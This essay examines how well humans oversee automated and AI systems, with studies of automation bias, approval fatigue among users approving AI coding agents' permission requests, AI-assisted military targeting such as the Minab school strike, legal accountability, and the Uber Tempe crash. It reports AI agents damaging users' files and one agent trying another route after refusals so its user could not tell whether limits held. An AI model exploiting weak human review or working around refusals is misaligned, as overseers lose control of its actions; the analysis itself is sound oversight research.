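A monitor who feels fully responsible for a machine's errors may still not notice them. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received images on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3, missing about twice as many.

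Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about as much of it, and reported feeling equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people with a robot partner looked at the defects without taking them in. The study was small, but it suggests that reminding monitors of their responsibility may not make them better at the job.

### Watching for rare errors

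In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers automate an industrial process because they consider its operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

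People who review an AI system's outputs usually see many outputs but few errors. Suppose 1 output in 500 is wrong and a reviewer checks 100 a day. She will encounter an error about once a week on average. If the errors fall at random, more than a third of her weeks will contain none ($0.998^{500} \approx 0.37$). If she spends four minutes on each output, she will work about 33 hours per error.

She will also sometimes object to outputs that are correct. If she catches every error but mistakes 1% of the correct outputs for errors, she will raise about five false alarms and one real one each week. Five out of six of her objections will be wrong, even though she is an excellent reviewer. Her colleagues may start to discount her objections, and she may start to doubt them herself.

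Errors are also harder to see when they are rare. When people search for rare targets, such as weapons in baggage or tumours in mammograms, they miss a larger share than when targets are common. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Airports try to counter it by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, so that screeners find something more often.

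### Complacency and automation bias

After a long run of correct outputs, a monitor comes to expect more of them. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experimental research on two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a loan officer to overlook a misread income because the model didn't flag the file, or to refuse a sound application because the model gave it a low score.

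Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In the circuit-board experiment, participants had the evidence but seem to have paid too little attention to it.

A reviewer who has seen thousands of correct outputs can reasonably check somewhat less, since she has learned something about the system. But she can judge its error rate only by the errors she notices. If the reviewer in the example notices one error in five, she will see a mistake about every five weeks and may conclude that the system errs once in 2,500 outputs. She takes each error she misses for a correct output, which gives her another reason to check less.

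### Skill, time and something to check against

Monitoring also erodes the skills it requires. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one, because manual skill and knowledge fade without use. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a monitor who must suddenly take over has no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

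Even a skilled reviewer needs time. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that the people who oversee automated decisions on Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). At forty seconds a file, the loan officer would review 720 files in an eight-hour day. If one file in 500 contained an error, she would see one or two errors a day instead of one a week, but would have little chance of recognising them.

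Programmers have a similar problem reviewing code written by AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code the agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

More time doesn't help a monitor who has nothing to compare the output with. Bainbridge, and later Matthias, pointed out that a machine may weigh too many factors too quickly for its operator to check. The operator can then only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor test of the computer. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". That description is too strong for errors that are easy to recognise, such as an income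 figure that doesn't match the applicant's payslip, but it fits the bank's seventy discriminatory refusals, because each looked sound by itself.

Approval requests often leave out the evidence a user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Even a user who reads the request carefully may not know what that code does. Because the study looked only at reports of damage, it can't show how often users prevented damage.

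### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this shows that many people click by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate can't establish this by itself. In the example with one error in 500, a reviewer who catches a share $c$ of the errors and never objects wrongly has an approval rate of

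$$1-\frac{c}{500}$$

A reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if she caught everything and 100% if she never looked. An excellent reviewer with five false alarms a week would approve 98.8%. A rate of 97% is therefore compatible with careful review if nearly all the requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because it suggests that they can be critical of the same agent. But they may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

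Planting errors is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's own automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisably dangerous. If the reviewer in the example caught errors at the testers' rate, she would notice one about every seven weeks.

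Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their work. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during a session, because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

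Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such actions can do harm that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password.

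Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used them. Because these are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, they are stronger evidence that awareness isn't enough to ensure close review than that it makes people careless.

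*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set. An approval click is therefore weak evidence that a user understood an action or could have prevented it.

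### When checkers rely on each other

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding a second checker, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. If each checker independently finds 70% of the errors, together they will find $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ of them. But each may put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people cross-checked the decisions of an automated chemical plant. Two people working at the same time checked no more decisions in total than one person did alone.

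Loafing may come partly from diffusion of responsibility. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites a study of 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why members of larger teams loafed more. Blaming and dehumanising others also helped to explain this.

Double checks did better in Cymek's own experiments, in which participants searched images designed to resemble mammograms for a rare letter E. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Pairs still found 6.1 of the nine targets in the final part of that experiment, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. However, the marks were scripted, and Cymek calculated the pairs' scores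 by combining separate results. Colleagues who actually shared their findings might influence each other more.

When the other checker is a machine, only the human can slacken. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed about 5% of defects. If its human partners had checked as well as people working alone, about 0.8% of defects would have got past both of them. Because they checked less well, about 1.8% did. That is still much lower than the 20% that people missed without the robot, so the pair lost only part of the expected benefit of a second check.

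Human review may make a machine's developer less careful, though it doesn't directly affect how the machine works. A vendor may tolerate more errors in its loan model because it expects bank staff to catch them, while the staff assume that the vendor has tested the model thoroughly.

### Choosing to check

People don't always delegate fully to an AI when they can. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, watched short videos. They answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer attributed to an AI. After each of the 392 trials, they said how they would use the AI on a similar task. They chose to use it and verify its output in 58.7% of trials, reject its help in 29.1% and delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they trusted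 the AI highly, they chose to verify its output or reject its help 79% of the time.

People who choose to verify an AI's answer may still miss its errors. Chiatti and colleagues asked participants what they would do in future, but didn't have them carry out the checks or measure whether those checks would have worked. Participants had also watched each video and answered the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer, which gave them independent evidence that many monitors lack. Their caution seemed to weaken over only seven tasks, as the odds of a more permissive choice rose by about 22% with each task. That estimate is uncertain, and the rise could reflect learning or growing comfort as well as fatigue.

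Some people also monitor selectively in real use. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often do so during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Focusing on difficult moments may use limited attention better than approving every command, if the dangerous actions happen while the user is looking.

### Laws that depend on the monitor

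Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight to make their algorithms safe. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and identified two flaws: people are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. The policies can also put frontline staff in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

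Green based the first claim on earlier research, not on tests of the 41 policies. In that research, people deferred to automated advice, judged its quality poorly and often overrode it in the wrong cases. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and go through public review before adopting it. His criticism still applies to current policy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as the safeguard that US policymakers are adopting almost by default, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state legislation.

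The newer experiments support Green's demand for evidence more than they support a general claim that people can't oversee machines. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but the students with the robot partner found two-thirds of the defects the robot had missed. Performance seems to depend heavily on the task, so an agency can't assume that a reviewer who works well in one setting will do so in another. It could test its own staff by planting known errors among their cases and counting how many they catch under their normal workload.

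## Who answers for a wrongful strike chosen with AI?

An army can't reverse a strike on the wrong building the way a bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal once someone notices it. Targeting also involves more people than lending does, and most of them know the target only from a file.

A strike on a fixed site usually begins with an intelligence database entry that gives a building's location and use. Software may combine this entry with satellite images and other reports, suggest the building as a target and rank it against others. Analysts then check the target, military lawyers review it, a commander approves it and a crew fires.

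| Link in the chain | What it can take into account | What could stop the strike there |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Changes at the site, if recent images are available | Correcting the record |
| Targeting software | Only the data it receives | Flagging a conflict in the data, if someone built that check |
| Target reviewer | The record, the images and anything else there is time to look up | Removing the target or asking for more checks |
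| Military lawyer | The file's description of the target and the expected civilian harm | Advising that the strike would be unlawful |
| Commander | The file, the advice and the urgency of the mission | Refusing, delaying or ordering more checks |
| Missile crew | Often little more than coordinates | Refusing a plainly unlawful order |

The commander has the most power to stop a strike but usually knows less about the building than the analyst does. The lawyer mostly judges whether the target would be lawful if the file were accurate, so even a careful lawyer may not object to a strike on a school if the file describes it as a naval building.

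### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

Software contributed to a mistaken strike decades before modern AI. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) names automation bias as a primary cause of the crew's decision to fire on the airliner. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew fired despite contradictory data. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, instead found that Aegis had worked as designed and had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards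 them. The captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The inquiry found that the crew expected an attack and misread evidence against one, so automation bias does not fully explain the shootdown. A general instruction to trust the machine less might not have saved the airliner. The US investigators called the shootdown "a tragic and regrettable accident", and no officer faced a court martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

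### Twenty seconds for each name

The captain of the *Vincennes* had to judge one aircraft, but Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) reports that Israeli officers had to judge thousands of people in Gaza. In the investigation, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the news site *Local Call*, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

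The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human". The army had reportedly found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked would have been marked wrongly. Checking a target's sex could catch a few of these errors, but it couldn't distinguish a male fighter from a male civilian.

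The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently. Outsiders can't easily check the officers' account because the officers were anonymous. But their account and the military's don't fully conflict, since analysts could have been too rushed to follow the rules.

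If the officers' account is accurate, those who approved names after 20 seconds still bear some responsibility, because they knew how little they were checking. Whoever accepted the error rate and set the pace bears more. The officers also said the army had permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. A more accurate Lavender would not have prevented those deaths, because they resulted from a policy people chose.

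Even with more than 20 seconds, people may defer to a machine whose advice is random. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of images labeled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

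In both experiments, participants reversed their judgment in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decisions about killing changed accordingly. To see what this does to accuracy, suppose someone is right 70% of the time, hears disagreement on half of the trials and gives way in 60% of those. Their accuracy falls to

$$0.5(0.7)+0.5\,(0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6)=0.58$$

Reconsidering after a disagreement is sensible if the adviser has better information. These participants were unsure of their memory and couldn't find out that the robot's advice was random. They also weren't soldiers, and no lives were at stake. The experiments are good evidence that people overtrust a confident machine when they're uncertain, but weaker evidence about how often trained officers do so.

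### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been classified as part of it. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk and found that the school was hit twice. Children had moved to the upper floor after the first hit, and the second struck that floor.

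Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from 156 to about 180. In March, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gave at least 175, a figure many early accounts share, while Iranian state media have reported 168. The UN mission's later figure is at least 156. Its total of 178, reported in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), also includes 22 people killed in a second strike that day, in Lamerd. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also gives 156 deaths at the school, 120 of them children. There is still no final count, but 156 is the best-supported minimum.

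The mistake seems to have started years earlier. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises *Los Angeles Times* reporting. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

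That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance. The school also appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings.

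People had several later chances to find the error. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, keeps a target list that military lawyers review. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers would normally look at each target again, and they could ask for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison. It is also unclear whether Central Command had used target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

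### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It can suggest and rank targets, propose weapons and reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude is built into it. O'Connor reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams worked in parallel, and much of the target list existed beforehand, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

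Accounts of the AI's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says the military uses Claude to scan and summarise documents, and uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He says the Minab compound probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades. Neither account establishes that Maven suggested this building.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the human analysts who had missed the school. But Bloomberg reported overreliance on AI in September, and in November O'Connor listed it as an alleged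 cause alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

The old record fits Albergotti's explanation well. His claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error is less convincing. A program given only the old record would probably have repeated the error, unless someone had set it up to check recent images or public listings. Some targeting experts now want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. That check would have been useful at Minab whether or not Maven suggested the target.

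Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to combine the explanations, arguing that even if AI didn't create the false intelligence, it turned that intelligence into an operational decision faster and left less opportunity to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but whether it's true of the school depends on what Maven did with the record, which the Pentagon hasn't disclosed. A slower process would have helped only if somebody had used the time to look beyond the file, since earlier reviewers weren't under that time pressure and still failed to correct it.

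### An inquiry nobody can read

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June President Trump cited an investigation when he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 26 November it still hadn't released the findings.

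The UN mission published its own report on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at both Minab and Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't binding. Central Command has denied responsibility for Lamerd. For the report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and photographs. Iran left nearly three dozen requests for information unanswered, and the US did not answer requests made in June.

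The mission concluded that the school building at Minab was the intended point of impact, though this doesn't mean that anyone intended to hit a school. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there, but failed to verify it adequately. The mission judged this worse than negligence because the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

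If the mission is right about the commander, the old database record can't fully explain the strike. Somebody would have had a more recent reason to choose the building, and so a chance to check what it was, which would make the failure harder to excuse.

### Intent, recklessness and accident

A criminal court would have to establish what a particular person intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, forbids intentionally directing attacks at civilians or civilian buildings. Someone who believes that a school is a naval building doesn't intend to attack a school. Other authorities accept a lower standard for some war crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians could include doing so recklessly, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. It excluded mere negligence.

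Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the strike may be criminal even if US leaders would never deliberately hit a school. But recklessness is hard to prove against anyone in a long chain. Suppose the 2019 analyst knew that the building had changed but had no part in the strike, and the commander who ordered it never saw the analyst's note. The United States as a whole had the warning and fired the missile, but neither person did both.

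The UN mission could combine what different officials knew because its finding was about a state. A prosecutor has to find a person who recognised the risk and went ahead, or who deliberately avoided learning about it. Prosecuting a superior for failing to control subordinates doesn't solve the problem, because this liability generally requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, list programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders and their superiors as people who might be held responsible when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. They also observe that UN experts have concentrated on fully autonomous weapons, although armies already use decision-support systems such as Lavender.

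The question of who answers for a wrongful strike also arises without AI. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US commander called it a mistake in testimony to the Senate, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (2024). The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, explaining that it usually reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts. *“Mistakes” in War* recommends both legal responsibility for recklessness and reforms to the system that produces such errors.

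Other rules require less proof about anyone's state of mind. Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every breach of the laws of war is a war crime. A state can breach its duty to verify targets even if no individual committed a crime. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that this duty covers the entire targeting process, including any stage that uses AI. If so, an army can't meet the duty just by having an officer look at the result.

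Individuals could also face charges under American military law. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests prosecuting neglect of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. This seems more promising than a war crimes trial, but the easiest duty to prove may belong to a junior reviewer with a written checklist, while the officials who left the databases unconnected for years had broader, vaguer duties. The reviewer could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

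### The signature, the pace or the institution

US officials emphasise that a person made the decision. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. It doesn't set a minimum review time or require a person to approve each attack.

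The directive has little bearing on a case like Minab. A Tomahawk sent to coordinates that people have approved doesn't choose its own target. Software that recommends targets to a person isn't an autonomous weapon either. The strike could therefore have complied with the directive while relying on a file that contained false information.

The official view is right that the final decision matters. A commander who can refuse a strike has a duty to ask whether the intelligence is current. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify it. But how much blame an officer deserves for approving a wrongful strike depends on what the file contained, how much time the officer had, and whether anyone had concealed or ignored a warning. The officer's approval also doesn't excuse anyone earlier in the chain.

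Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks reviewers have too little time to make sure targets are legitimate. On this view, the speed and volume of targeting make approval a formality. The Lavender officers' account is the best evidence for it, because they described both how much time they had and how little they checked. Minab is weaker evidence, because reviewers had apparently missed the school over several years and an extra hour with the same file might have changed nothing. Faster targeting could still have mattered by increasing the number of old records the military acted on in one day.

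Crootof blames the Pentagon, arguing that it had a deeply flawed way of choosing targets and that blaming AI would distract from this. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry out the plan. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Crootof writes, the Pentagon eliminated those jobs and closed the institutions involved.

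Her argument fits the known facts best, though it doesn't show that the lost staff would have caught this error. Several officials could have prevented the strike without unusual foresight by connecting the analyst's tool to the target database, requiring vetting before the first day of a war, or comparing the file with a public listing. If blame should match control, the people responsible for those arrangements deserve a large share, while a missile crew that had only coordinates deserves almost none. A commander who skipped vetting would deserve much more than one who ordered it and received false assurances, and the unpublished inquiry may already record which happened.

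Minab therefore looks much more like the problem of many hands than the gap Sparrow feared, in which nobody controls or foresees a weapon's choice. Old target records were a known problem. The institution under investigation also holds the evidence, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Palantir and Anthropic might deserve part of the blame if their software failed to act on a warning it had received, but nothing public establishes that it did. Crootof adds that US military contractors are generally protected from product liability, which weakens their financial reason to prevent such failures.

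She also wants a way to compensate victims of wartime accidents, because even a successful war crimes prosecution may bring them no money. Payment would not depend on finding a culprit. It would formally recognise the harm and give the military another reason to avoid causing it. The UN mission likewise called for full reparations.

But compensation has limits. The families of Flight 655 waited eight years for a settlement, and it didn't identify anyone who deserved blame. A rich state could also treat payments as an ordinary cost of war. Payments would probably change conduct only if they came with a public account of the cause. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the effects of strikes matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. An army that never checks can't learn which of its tools or habits led to the deaths.

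### Harm to the people in the chain

The people who carry out a strike may blame themselves regardless of what an inquiry finds. Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame or anger that can follow when someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Kate Devitt describes how military systems can cause moral injury in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (2022), a book chapter about civilian harm by human and AI teams. "Bad" soldiers commit crimes, and "mad" ones aren't capable of being responsible. Armies "cook" good soldiers by putting them in situations where they can't make sound decisions but are still part of the killing.

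Devitt expects that some of these people may become detached, while others may suffer moral injury or take the blame for the whole system. One of the officers who described Lavender said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A sailor who fired at Minab believing the file might feel like Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child without being at fault. How people react doesn't show how much blame they deserve. The detached officer may have approved a name he had barely checked, while the distressed sailor may have had no way to know about the school.

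Devitt proposes separating these cases by adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers use to reconstruct difficult decisions. She also adapts workplace safety methods to identify psychological risks before an army uses a system. The chapter is conceptual and doesn't measure how often AI-assisted targeting causes moral injury. Still, her proposal has a practical advantage over reassuring operators that the machine did it or that a commander approved the strike, because operators could learn what they could have known and refused, and the army could learn which jobs it should never have given them.

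## Who answers for a crash when the car was steering?

Dozens of people can be involved in a wrongful strike, but a car that steers itself usually has one person in the driver's seat. How much blame that person deserves for a crash depends first on whether she was supposed to be watching the road.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car must handle all the driving itself within the area and conditions its makers designed it for, so nobody needs to be ready to drive.

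Taking over is slower than pressing a pedal, because the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have travelled about half a mile in that time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, many with a hazard ahead, and found an average of 2.7 seconds. But a driver can take the wheel before she understands what is in front of her.

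### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

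| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
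| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle directly ahead and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was walking into the car's lane. Its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to expect them, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

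Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, to prevent violent stops for false alarms. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than that, the software waited a second to check the hazard and give the driver a chance to intervene, but it didn't alert her when that second began. If a crash was unavoidable when the second ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

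Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they are probably optimistic, but a British test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably. Uber got the two systems working together within nine months of the crash.

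Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez could not reasonably have been expected to react to the alert, which came a fifth of a second before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alert. But she was at fault for not watching the road. Uber's rules required her to watch it continuously, with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

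Uber's own failures went back months. It had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in less than a year. It had no safety division to find out how many others were doing the same.

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which seems only partly right. Complacency could explain why a driver's eyes wander after an hour of faultless steering, but Vasquez had put her phone in the console before she left the garage. Still, she had already ridden the route 73 times with the software in control, which may have persuaded her that it was safe to look away.

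### Who had control, and who was charged

Under the control-against-blame test, neither party has much of an excuse. If a careful driver would have prevented the death nine times out of ten, and a careful company would have done so equally often by keeping the Volvo's braking or an equivalent, each deserves about half of the blame. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors, which would lower both shares somewhat.

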